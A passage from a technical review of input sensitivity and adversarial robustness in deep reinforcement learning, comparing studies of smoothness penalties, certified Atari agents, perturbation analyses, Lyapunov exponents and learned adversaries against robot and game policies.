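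He and Nakamura therefore penalised stiffness above a separate limit for each direction, instead of the overall size of the Jacobian. They compared this with an ordinary limit of 2.0 on the Jacobian's spectral norm, and found that lower limits made the robot unstable.

On the real robot, the researchers tied a 2.5-kilogram weight to one hand and dropped the weight. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 for a policy trained without the penalty. When the robot stepped onto a foam pad, its rotation rate fluctuated about half as much as with the comparison policy. These tests change the robot's true state but leave its observations correct, so they provide little evidence about robustness to false observations. The comparison policy was also jerkier than usual, because the researchers had removed its penalty for jerky actions and reduced related penalties to a tenth.

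Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, worked on a penalty that compares the policy's response at a state with its response at a random point nearby. The size of the robot's last movement determines what counts as nearby. The original version was meant to penalise a given output change more heavily at closer points, but it had little effect, and they traced this to three faults:

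1. It measured distance by the largest coordinate. With 27 inputs, the largest coordinate of a random point averages 96% of its maximum, so nearly every point counted as far away and received the lowest weight.
2. It measured output changes on a scale that levels off at 1, so the steepest places gave training almost no gradient to follow. The new version uses a form of KL divergence, which has no upper limit.
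3. It averaged the penalty over states. The new version gives steeper states more weight. If two states have penalties of 0.1 and 1.0, the second has about five times as much influence on training.

The researchers tested policies on three simulated tasks, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the observations. They used two learning algorithms, with 20 training runs for each. The new penalty made actions smoother from one step to the next in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and raised the return in five. Penalizing the gradient only at the true observation left one policy jittery under noise, probably because the gradient was still large at nearby observations.

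On Ant, where the reward depends mainly on speed, stronger smoothing steadily lowered the return. On a real four-legged robot, the penalty reduced the energy used in walking. When the researchers gave sudden sideways commands at double speed, the robot fell over under the ordinary policy but stayed upright under the smoothed one. This was a demonstration rather than a measured comparison, and neither test involved an adversary.

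Low sensitivity also does not reliably protect against changes in the robot or the ground. In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) penalised only the gradient of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The policy's local Lipschitz constant still fell by 7% to 28%, depending on the strength of the penalty. They tested a bounding gait with altered friction and body mass. Under the largest alterations, the lowest average reward was 9.0 for the standard agent, 3.1 for an agent whose Lipschitz constant was 16% lower, and 9.1 for one whose Lipschitz constant was 28% lower.

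### Measured constants and success rates

If lower sensitivity generally made policies better, lower measured constants should go with higher success in larger networks too. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this by comparing two ways of training robots to copy human demonstrations, using the same architectures with about 20 million parameters. A regression policy predicts an action in one step. A flow policy starts from a first guess, usually random noise, and refines it over nine steps.

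By the measured constants, flow policies responded less sharply to small differences in their observations, although many researchers had assumed that a sharper response explained their success. The success rates below are averages over three architectures.

| Task | Constant, regression | Constant, flow | Success, regression | Success, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block into place) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 87% | 93% |
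| Kitchen (a series of household tasks) | 14.07 | 12.43 | 90% | 96% |
| Tool-Hang (assembling a frame and hanging a tool) | 1.71 | 1.41 | 46% | 66% |

On each task, the less sensitive policy succeeded more often, but the size of the difference in sensitivity did not predict the gain. On Push-T, the less sensitive policy had half the constant and a success rate 6 percentage points higher, while on Tool-Hang its constant was less than a fifth lower and its success rate was 20 points higher. Pan and colleagues attribute the flow policies' advantage to their staying closer, in unfamiliar states, to the kinds of action the demonstrators took, rather than to lower sensitivity.

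Their constant also mixes the policy's response with the task's dynamics. To avoid impossible observations, they added noise to the demonstrator's action, let the simulator run for one step, and recorded how much the policy's next action changed. They divided that change by the size of the action noise, not by the resulting change in the observation. If the same noise moves the observation twice as far in one task as in another, the constant roughly doubles even if the policy is equally sensitive in both. The constants for the two policies on one task are comparable, but the value of 14 for Kitchen does not show that its policies are more sensitive than those for Tool-Hang. Pan and colleagues also did not attack the policies, so the success rates measure how well the policies work with true observations, not how much performance they would lose under attack.

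## Probes of trained policies: where sensitivity remains or moves

A policy with low overall sensitivity still responds to some changes in its input. Researchers have to test the trained policy to find out which changes it responds to and whether it should.

Most of the direct evidence comes from four studies from 2021 to 2024, all by the same researcher. They compare standard Atari agents with agents trained with SA-DDQN, which is SA-DQN applied to a common variant of DQN. Each comparison covers two to four games and averages over about ten episodes or runs, so independent checks are especially valuable.

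### A shift towards low spatial frequencies

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, used the Carlini–Wagner method to search for the smallest perturbation that would change an agent's action. Unlike attacks that use all of a fixed size limit, this method makes the perturbation as small as it can. Korkmaz then used a Fourier transform to split each perturbation into patterns of different spatial frequency. Brightening the whole screen evenly has a frequency of zero, while a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest frequency the screen can show.

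In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations that changed a robust agent's action had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that changed a standard agent's. Smoother, broader patterns therefore misled the robust agents most easily.

This could be a good sign if the agent has learned to ignore pixel noise and rely on larger objects, but it could also be a new weakness to broad changes, such as a change in lighting. The spectrum alone isn't enough to tell which, and no other group appears to have repeated the measurement.

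### Action changes inside a certified budget

All of these perturbations changed each pixel by less than 1/255, the budget SA-DQN trains for. Korkmaz concluded that the Carlini–Wagner method can overcome the certified defence.

But a valid certificate guarantees that no allowed perturbation changes the action, so the states where the action changed can't have been certified. How many uncertified states a robust agent has depends on how it was trained. For agents trained with convex relaxation, Li and colleagues could certify 82% of actions in RoadRunner, 99% in BankHeist and 100% in Freeway. For agents trained with PGD, they could certify 25% in Freeway and none in the other two games.

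Korkmaz doesn't say which version the study used, or whether the affected states had certificates. In RoadRunner and BankHeist, both versions leave some states uncertified. In Freeway, the relaxation version certified every state in Li and colleagues' test, so Korkmaz's agent there probably used PGD or came from a less successful training run. The result shows that training for a budget doesn't guarantee a certificate in every state, but it doesn't show that a certificate failed.

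### Which pixels change the action

The 2021 study also mapped sensitivity across the screen. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded

$$K(i,j)=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a'),$$

where $a^*$ is the agent's usual action and $a'$ is the action it picks with pixel $(i,j)$ set to zero. If the action stays the same, the entry is 0. Otherwise it is the loss that the agent's own scores predict. The map adds up these entries over many states.

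Korkmaz measured how concentrated a map is by dividing its $\ell_1$ norm by its $\ell_2$ norm. If $k$ pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter, this ratio is $\sqrt k$, so squaring it gives an equivalent number of pixels.

| Game | Ratio, standard | Ratio, robust | Equivalent pixels, standard | Equivalent pixels, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
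| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 1.95 | 2,480 | 4 |

In all four games, the robust agent's sensitivity was concentrated on far fewer pixels than the standard agent's. In some games the location changed too. The standard RoadRunner agent was most sensitive to several rows in a part of the screen that the agent can't visit, while the robust one was most sensitive to a single column elsewhere. In Freeway, the sensitive pixels moved from the agent's path to a regular grid. In BankHeist the two patterns were similar, and the standard agent's included the fuel gauge, which a good player has to watch.

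The ratio measures how sensitivity is distributed but not how much there is, so multiplying every entry in the map by ten leaves it unchanged. An agent whose action almost never changes will also have a map with only a few nonzero entries, so the figure for Pong may simply reflect a very stable agent. Turning a white pixel black changes it by 255 grey levels, which is far beyond the training budget. The test also can't detect sensitivity at pixels that are already black.

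Another measure of concentration gave nearly the opposite result for Pong. Korkmaz applied a softmax to the map and computed its entropy. For the robust agent, this entropy corresponds to about 5,200 equally important pixels instead of four. A softmax turns small entries into nearly equal shares, so this measure depends heavily on the scale of the scores.

Korkmaz also tried a second kind of map, which records the cross-entropy between the action probabilities before and after the change. Its ratio was between 83.9 and 84 for every agent, and 84 is the highest value possible on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. This is because cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the original action probabilities. That entropy is the same for every pixel, so it adds a constant to the whole map and hides the differences between pixels. Mapping the KL divergence alone would avoid this.

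A response to irrelevant inputs isn't always harmful. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a robot that can see a nearby person whose position is irrelevant to its task. The robot's policy kept substantial input weights on that position, and a person moving adversarially could disrupt the policy. When the person walked naturally during training, the policy still kept substantial weights on the position, but adversarial movements no longer had an apparent effect. The paper doesn't settle why, but suggests that the robot had seen enough different positions to respond correctly to them. Later layers can also cancel the input layer's output, so input weights are a poor measure of a policy's sensitivity.

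### Directions shared with standard policies

Huang and colleagues (2017) found that perturbations designed for one policy also disrupt others that learned the same task. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether this extends to robust policies.

The test added the same perturbation, taken from one random state of a standard agent, to every observation of a robust agent. The perturbation was small enough that random noise of the same $\ell_2$ length did little harm. The table shows how much of its score the robust agent lost, where 100% means it did as badly as an agent that always picks the worst action.

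| Game | Random noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2% | 40% | 55% |
| Pong | 2% | 100% | 66% |
| BankHeist | 6% | 76% | 24% |

A perturbation made without any information about the robust agent or the current frame can therefore do a lot of damage. In RoadRunner, a perturbation from the game CrazyClimber did more damage than one from RoadRunner. Korkmaz argues that the games contain features that help an agent choose actions but are easy to disturb, and that agents from both kinds of training use them.

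The shared weakness is real, but it probably lies beyond the range of perturbations that the training covered, which limits what this shows about robust training. Agents tolerate random noise far larger than the attacks that defeat them, so a perturbation of the same length as harmless noise can be well outside the training budget. In Pong, SA-DQN agents lost no points to a ten-step attack with a budget of 1/255, which suggests that the perturbation that made the agent fail completely was larger than that.

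The same study found that one fixed perturbation can do more harm than perturbations computed separately for each state. For a standard agent in JamesBond, the fixed perturbation lowered the score by 61%, while the separately computed ones lowered it by only 10%. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles.

### One direction for a whole episode

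Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the single direction that best summarises an agent's sensitivity across the states it visits. Let $g_i$ be the gradient that FGSM would use in state $i$. The principal direction is the unit vector $z$ that maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z\cdot g_i)^2.$$

The sensitivity measure has one entry per input, so it can be displayed as an image. For robust agents, the image showed separate, tightly concentrated patches in different places from the standard agent's. The sensitivity remained after robust training, but much of it had moved.

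This result can be reconciled with the 2022 finding that robust and standard agents share vulnerable directions, because a large enough perturbation can do harm even along a direction that isn't the agent's most sensitive one. The 2024 study is only loosely consistent with the earlier finding of a shift to low frequencies, because the robust agents' principal directions were spread more evenly over the spectrum.

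Korkmaz compared the robust and standard images by eye. A numerical comparison between separate runs of the same agent shows how reliable such images are. The direction from one run captured 0.99 of the principal sensitivity in another run for Freeway, but only 0.49 for Pong, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the difference between two agents' images in Pong could therefore be due to chance.

The size of the gradient also varied more from state to state for the robust agents in RoadRunner and Freeway, which Korkmaz interprets as bursts of extreme instability. But the plots show standardised values, so they don't show whether the robust agents were more sensitive in absolute terms. The gradient shrinks when the action margin is large, so its size will vary sharply for an agent that alternates between clear choices and near ties, even if the agent's scores are equally sensitive to the input in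 every state.

### Brightness, rotation and blur

The perturbations so far are patterns that an attacker computes from a network. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) instead applied the same simple image change to every frame, without using information about the policy. Korkmaz also tested RADIAL, a robust training method that penalises overlap between the ranges of scores that different actions can take within the budget. The table shows the percentage of its score that each agent lost.

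| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88.1 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Compression artefacts | 96.0 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 |
| Perspective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Blur | 0.3 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 80.5 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Rotation | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
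| Shift | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The changes looked small, with rotations of 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 3 degrees in Pong, and shifts of one or two pixels. They still ruined nearly every agent's performance, so robust training gave little protection against them.

The table doesn't show that robust agents are more fragile than standard agents. Korkmaz used the settings that had already defeated the standard agents, so the robust ones had little room to do worse. Agents lost less than 95% of their score in only four of the 36 cases, all involving robust agents. In one of these, blur had almost no effect on the SA-DDQN agent in BankHeist.

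Better evidence for greater fragility comes from varying the strength of each change. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20, the robust policy collapsed almost completely, but the standard one was barely affected. The study's other settings make sense only if these numbers are grey levels, so the smallest change is about three times the training budget. Li and colleagues found that SA-DQN offers little protection against changes that large. In RoadRunner, the certified share fell from 82% to zero at two larger budgets, and the score under attack also fell sharply. But that doesn't explain why the standard agent coped with the same brightening. The robust agent was more sensitive in this direction. Uniform brightening has a spatial frequency of zero, which fits the shift that Korkmaz reported in 2021.

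Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), an independent group, agree in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that these image changes expose the brittleness of SA-DQN. They add that the changes don't alter the meaning of the scene. In Pong, for example, the distance between ball and paddle stays the same. The right action therefore hasn't changed, which makes the agents' failure hard to excuse. Defences that use a generative model to reconstruct the true image can undo some of the changes, and others are easy for a person to notice.

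### When a network responds too little

A network can also fail by giving the same output when a change to the input changes the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called inputs that exploit this failure "invariance-based adversarial examples" in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with an image classifier that can be run backwards. The network turns an image into a long list of numbers and uses only a few of them, the class scores, to classify it. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based version of the attack had the same effect on an ordinary classifier. The researchers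 attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss, which doesn't push the network to use every relevant feature once a few are enough to classify the images.

Those changes could be of any size. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) limited them to a perturbation budget and showed that robust training can cause the problem. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different correct label. A network that keeps its answer under every change up to some $\epsilon$ larger than $\epsilon^*$ must get that altered image wrong.

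The researchers tested this by altering images of handwritten digits to make people read them as a different digit, for example by changing about 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled the altered images. When the attack limited the number of changed pixels, an ordinary network agreed with the new label on 80% of the images that had changed people's answers, while five robust networks agreed on between 27% and 58%.

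One network was proven to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 images altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, the match rate was 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images where the alteration had made that label wrong.

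A budget of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, far more than the single grey level usual in Atari, but even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these altered images than an ordinary network. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, though networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the ordinary one.

### A displaced puck

The equivalent for an agent needs two real states, $s$ and $s'$, that look alike but call for different actions. Suppose the puck in Pong is about to pass just above the paddle in $s$ and just below it in $s'$. "Up" is right in $s$ and wrong in $s'$. If the policy chooses "up" in both, the mistake in $s'$ costs

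$$\max_a Q^*(s',a)-Q^*(s',\text{up}).$$

No attack in an SA-MDP can reveal this failure, because these attacks do not change the true state, so keeping the same action never lowers the reward. Here the true state changes, and a certificate that covers both observations guarantees the mistake. A constant policy would fail this test even though it would pass every stability test.

Whether a budget covers the displacement depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the puck covers two pixels, differs from the background by 0.4 and moves two pixels vertically in all four images. Sixteen inputs then change by 0.4, or 102 grey levels, which is far outside an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255. The $\ell_2$ length of the change is 1.6, or 408 if pixel values run from 0 to 255. That is only about twice the length of an attack that one of Barbara and colleagues' bounded Pong agents withstood. If the agent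 instead receives the puck's height as a number between 0 and 1, moving two pixels out of 84 changes that number by 0.024, which is well within a budget of 0.05.

Small differences in observations can matter even when no neural network is involved. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes a grid-world agent whose policy is optimal when it isn't attacked. An adversary can stop the agent from reaching its goal just by making it observe its position as a neighbouring cell. Taking the same action in neighbouring cells would protect the agent, but it would also prevent the turns its route requires.

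No one appears to have published a test of this kind on robustly trained policies. The test should be easier to run on a game than on images, because a simulator can replace the human labellers. A researcher could move the puck in the game's memory, try each action from the new state and keep the cases where the best action has changed. The researcher would then measure how often each policy still takes the old action in those cases.

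Agents may also suffer less from excessive invariance than classifiers do. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the problem goes unnoticed in classifiers partly because the altered digits are missing from the training and test data. A Pong agent sees the puck in many positions during ordinary play, so it should lose points if it ignores the puck's position, even without an attacker. Insensitivity to rare but important positions could still go unnoticed.

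The closest work on policies trains the two kinds of response together. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, studied robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, the robot had to put an object on a plate among other items. For each observation $o$, the researchers made one altered view $o_{\text{same}}$ with a different background and no distracting items, and another $o_{\text{moved}}$ with the target object in a new position. They then added two terms to the usual PPO loss:

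$$\alpha\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o_{\text{same}})\big)-\beta\,\min\Big(c,\;D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o_{\text{moved}})\big)\Big).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalises a response to irrelevant changes, and the $\beta$ term rewards a response to the moved target, up to $c$. The table shows success rates for one of the two tested models in scenes that differed from those in training.

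| Training | Average of four kinds of change | New target positions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.3% | 56.5% |
| With the $\alpha$ term | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| With the $\beta$ term | 48.0% | 53.3% |
| With both | 62.9% | 69.4% |

Most of the gain came from ignoring irrelevant changes, and the $\beta$ term helped mainly when combined with the other term. On its own, it slightly lowered success with new target positions, although it might seem best suited to that case. One likely reason is that it rewards any change of action, whether or not the new action is right. The researchers didn't attack the policies or test whether ordinary smoothness regularisation makes a policy ignore a moved target.

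### The same norm for a good and a bad policy

Suppose a Pong agent chooses between "up" and "down" by the gap between their scores, and this gap depends only on the puck's height and the screen's brightness. The three agents below are invented.

| Agent | Slope for puck height | Slope for brightness | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Robust, follows the puck | 3 | 0 | 3 |
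| Robust, follows the brightness | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Both robust agents are 40% less sensitive than the standard one, as measured by the gradient norm. One has lost only a response that the task didn't require, while the other can no longer detect the puck. A single overall number doesn't distinguish these cases because it leaves out both the direction of the sensitivity and its relevance to the task. Measuring the responses to a moved puck and to a brighter screen separately would show the difference.

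## Whole episodes: when sensitivity per step misleads

The measures so far compare a policy's responses at a single moment. Over an episode, each action changes the state, the new state determines the next observation, and the policy responds again. This cycle, called a closed loop, can shrink or amplify the effect of a perturbation. The evidence comes from control tasks and games and may not apply to agents built on language models.

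### A controller that responds too little

Suppose a controller has to keep a quantity $x$ at zero. Left alone, $x$ grows by 20% at every step. The controller observes $x$ with an error $d$ of at most $\epsilon$ and applies a correction proportional to what it observes:

$$x' = 1.2x + u,\qquad u=-k(x+d),\qquad |d|\le\epsilon.$$

The gain $k$ is the controller's input sensitivity, since an observation error of $\epsilon$ changes the action by $k\epsilon$. Combining the two equations gives $x'=(1.2-k)x-kd$. Each step multiplies the existing deviation by $1.2-k$ and adds at most $k\epsilon$. If $|1.2-k|$ is below 1, the lasting deviation is at most

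$$\frac{k\epsilon}{1-|1.2-k|}.$$

| Gain $k$ | Change in action per step | Factor on the existing deviation | Lasting deviation, worst errors | Lasting deviation, constant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.1\epsilon$ | 1.1 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 0.3 | $0.3\epsilon$ | 0.9 | $3\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$ |
| 1.2 | $1.2\epsilon$ | 0 | $1.2\epsilon$ | $1.2\epsilon$ |
| 2 | $2\epsilon$ | −0.8 | $10\epsilon$ | $1.1\epsilon$ |

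The least sensitive controller, with $k=0.1$, fails worst. Its correction is too weak to offset the growth, so a constant error of $\epsilon$ moves $x$ from 0 to about $116\epsilon$ in 50 steps. Any small deviation would grow by itself, so the adversary only has to cause the first one.

Lowering $k$ from 2 to 1.2 reduces both the change in action and the worst lasting deviation. Lowering it further to 0.3 cuts the change in action by three quarters but makes the lasting deviation 2.5 times as large. A smoothness penalty favours both reductions in $k$, and only the ordinary training loss can prevent the second. Similarly, in Barbara and colleagues' pendulum experiments, robustness improved as the Lipschitz bound fell, until a bound of 3 made control worse.

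The last row shows that timing matters too. A constant error does little harm at $k=2$. To reach $10\epsilon$, the adversary has to reverse the sign of the error at every step, in time with the controller's overshooting. Both attacks change the action by $2\epsilon$ at every step, so a per-step measure gives them the same value, although the alternating attack does nine times as much damage.

### How fast small differences grow

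Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the closed loop directly. They started a deterministic simulator from two almost identical states, $s_0$ and $\hat s_0$, let the same policy control both, and estimated the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

$$\lambda_1=\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\hat s_0\to s_0}\ \frac1t\ln\frac{\|s_t-\hat s_t\|}{\|s_0-\hat s_0\|}.$$

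Over a long run, a tiny gap grows or shrinks by a factor of about $e^{\lambda_1}$ per step. In the feedback example, $\lambda_1$ is $\ln|1.2-k|$, which is 0.095 at $k=0.1$ and −0.105 at $k=0.3$. A negative exponent means the two runs converge. If the exponent is positive but the states stay within a limited region, the system is chaotic, and an approximate measurement isn't enough to predict its state far ahead.

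Young and Pugeault trained agents on seven simulated tasks with three algorithms. SAC and TD3 learn action values, while Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and improves its policy on the model's predictions. For each agent, they introduced gaps of 0.0001 at 20 starting states and tracked the gaps for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small.

SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simplest tasks, which involve moving a point or balancing a pole. On the other four (a two-legged walker standing, walking or running, and a simulated cheetah running), SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 all produced chaotic motion. Dreamer V3's exponent for standing was 0.169, so a gap grows by about 18% per step, from 0.0001 to 1 in about 55 steps. In one example with SAC, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different runs after 50 steps and quite different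 total rewards.

The effect of removing all input sensitivity depends on the system. An agent that did nothing, and so had no input sensitivity, had an exponent of zero on every task, meaning that small differences neither grew nor shrank, but it earned far less than the trained agents. In the feedback example, a controller that does nothing has an exponent of 0.18, because the system is unstable without control.

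A policy can have a positive exponent and still earn a high return. Dreamer V3 earned 973 of a possible 1,000 points on the standing task, where its exponent was highest. Two walkers half a stride apart can have very different joint angles and still earn the same reward.

The exponent also captures only part of an adversary's effect. A false observation changes an action, which moves the true state. The exponent describes how that displacement grows or shrinks afterwards, but not how large it was at first. In the feedback example, the exponent is lower at $k=2$ than at $k=0.3$ (−0.223 against −0.105), yet the worst lasting deviation is more than three times as large at $k=2$.

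Young and Pugeault tried to reduce chaos by training Dreamer V3 with a penalty on the variance among three predictions from each state. The predictions differ because the agent's model is random.

| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, standard | Reward, with penalty | Effect of penalty under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 | not reported |
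| Pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 | better |
| Pole, swing up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 | better |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 | similar |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 | better |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 | better |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 | similar |

The penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but made it negative on only one. The change in the exponent did not predict how much the agent benefited under noise. For the standing walker, the exponent fell by 61% without a clear gain, while for the pole swing-up it rose and the agent still performed better under noise. These tests, with three training runs per task, used Gaussian noise, so they don't show how the agents would perform against an adversary.

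### The largest change of action is seldom the most harmful

Attacks with different objectives can do very different amounts of damage within the same budget. Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on one SA-PPO Hopper agent, whose natural return was 3,523. The attack that searched for the largest change in the action distribution lowered the return to 2,997. The value-guided attack lowered it to 1,403, and combining the two objectives did no better, at 1,415. The kind of perturbation used in a worst-case KL measure therefore reduced this agent's return by 15%, while others within the same budget reduced it by 60%.

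The value-guided attack relies on action values learned from recordings of the agent, and these values must be insensitive to small changes in the action. Otherwise they can show steep drops that don't exist in the real task and misdirect the attack.

Both attacks choose each perturbation separately. An adversary that plans ahead can accept a harmless step now to steer the agent into a state where a later perturbation does more damage. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* shows how to train one, in an attack called SA-RL. If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train it without access to the agent's weights. In a later variant, PA-AD, the trained adversary chooses only the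 direction in which to push the policy, and an FGSM step finds an observation that pushes it that way.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports all four attacks on newly trained SA-PPO agents:

| Task | No attack | Largest action change | Value-guided | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,518 | 3,045 | 1,407 | 1,476 | 1,286 |
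| Walker2d | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,780 | 3,759 | 2,727 | 1,443 | 1,551 |
| Ant | 5,367 | 5,114 | 4,396 | 4,227 | 2,355 |

On Walker2d, the attack that searches for the largest action change reduced the agent's return by 1%, while PA-AD reduced it by 80%. A test using only the first attack would have made this agent look almost perfectly robust. Returns under PA-AD varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,152, so the agent sometimes withstood the attack and sometimes failed early.

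Large action changes can also be very harmful. For a standard PPO agent on HalfCheetah, the attack that searches for them cut the return from 5,048 to 918, slightly below the 1,049 under the value-guided attack. The learned adversaries did more damage, cutting the return to −213 and −69. A negative return on these tasks usually means that the robot is moving backwards, whereas earlier attacks had mostly made robots stop.

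### When the attacker wants a chosen behaviour

An attacker may care about what the agent does rather than about its reward. For example, an attacker could make a self-driving car slow down at a particular crossing to cause a traffic jam, and the car could still complete its journey. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) studied such attacks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, presented at ICLR 2026.

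Suppose the attacker earns a reward of its own, at most $\bar R$ per step, when the agent behaves as the attacker wants. Let $G$ be the increase in the attacker's total reward that the attack causes. For each step $t$, let $K_t$ be the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions on true and altered observations, averaged over the states that the unattacked agent visits at that step. Theorem 6.1 of the paper then amounts to

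$$G^2\le\frac{2\bar R^2}{1-\gamma}\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t K_t.$$

The defender can lower the right-hand side without knowing what the attacker wants. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives early steps more weight, because an early change of action can affect everything that follows.

The printed constant is too small when $G$ is a discounted sum, which is how the paper defines returns. In the invented example from earlier, one wrong action breaks the machine for good. Suppose the attacker gets 1 point for every step at which the machine is broken, and the attack triggers the wrong action with probability 0.001 per step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the attacker gains 9.1 points, but the theorem's bound is only 4.5. Dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ instead of $1-\gamma$ corrects the bound, raising it to 45. The relative weights of early and late steps stay the same.

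The theorem also applies to an attacker who only wants to lower the agent's reward, so early sensitivity matters for ordinary attacks as well. However, an upper bound does not prove that late sensitivity is harmless, because an attacker who needs a single wrong action near the end of an episode may get it from a policy that is sensitive only there.

Yamabe and colleagues used the theorem to design a penalty. It multiplies each state's term in the SA-PPO penalty by $\gamma^t$, so training smooths the policy most in states that tend to occur early. They tested it on a simulated robot arm with pairs of opposite tasks. For instance, an attacker might try to make an agent trained to open a window close it instead. The attack budget was 0.3 on standardised readings, four times the usual budget for Hopper. One of their attacks learns from 20 recorded demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker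 wants and needs no access to the agent's network.

The table shows the attacker's highest reward across six attacks, so low numbers mean a robust agent. ATLA trains the agent against an SA-RL-style learned adversary, and WocaR-PPO smooths the policy mainly where a wrong action would do the most harm.

| Attacker's task | Standard PPO | ATLA | WocaR-PPO | SA-PPO | Time-discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
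| Close a window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Close a tap | 3,409 | 4,108 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| Unlock a door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 1,073 | 787 | 691 |
| Close a drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |

In the first three rows, the two methods that smooth the policy everywhere were the most robust. ATLA gave little protection because it trains an agent against adversaries that try to lower its reward, and these attackers had other goals. WocaR-PPO has a related weakness, because the states that matter to the agent's reward are not always those that matter to the attacker. Low sensitivity is an advantage here because, unlike a high return under attack, it doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's goal.

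Across the ten tasks, the time-discounted penalty and SA-PPO were about equally robust except on the drawer task, where the time-discounted penalty gave no protection and the SA-PPO agent resisted the attack completely. Yamabe and colleagues link SA-PPO's success to a large loss of skill. Its reward without an attack was 2,156, compared with 4,237 for the agent trained with the time-discounted penalty. On average, time discounting raised the reward without an attack by 28.2%.

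Some of that gain may come from a weaker penalty. With $\gamma=0.99$, the average weight over 500 steps is about 0.2, so the discount removes most of the penalty as well as moving it towards the start. Yamabe and colleagues did find higher natural rewards over a wide range of penalty weights, but isolating the benefit of timing would require comparing equally robust agents.

### Agents with memory

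An agent with memory can respond to a false observation long after receiving it. Suppose an agent updates its memory $m$ with each observation $o$ and uses the result as its action:

$$m' = 0.9m+0.1o.$$

If only the current observation is wrong by $\epsilon$, the action changes by $0.1\epsilon$. If every observation is wrong by $\epsilon$ in the same direction, the action eventually changes by $\epsilon$. If the error alternates in sign, most of it cancels and the action changes by about $0.05\epsilon$. The action's gradient with respect to the current observation is 0.1 in all three cases.

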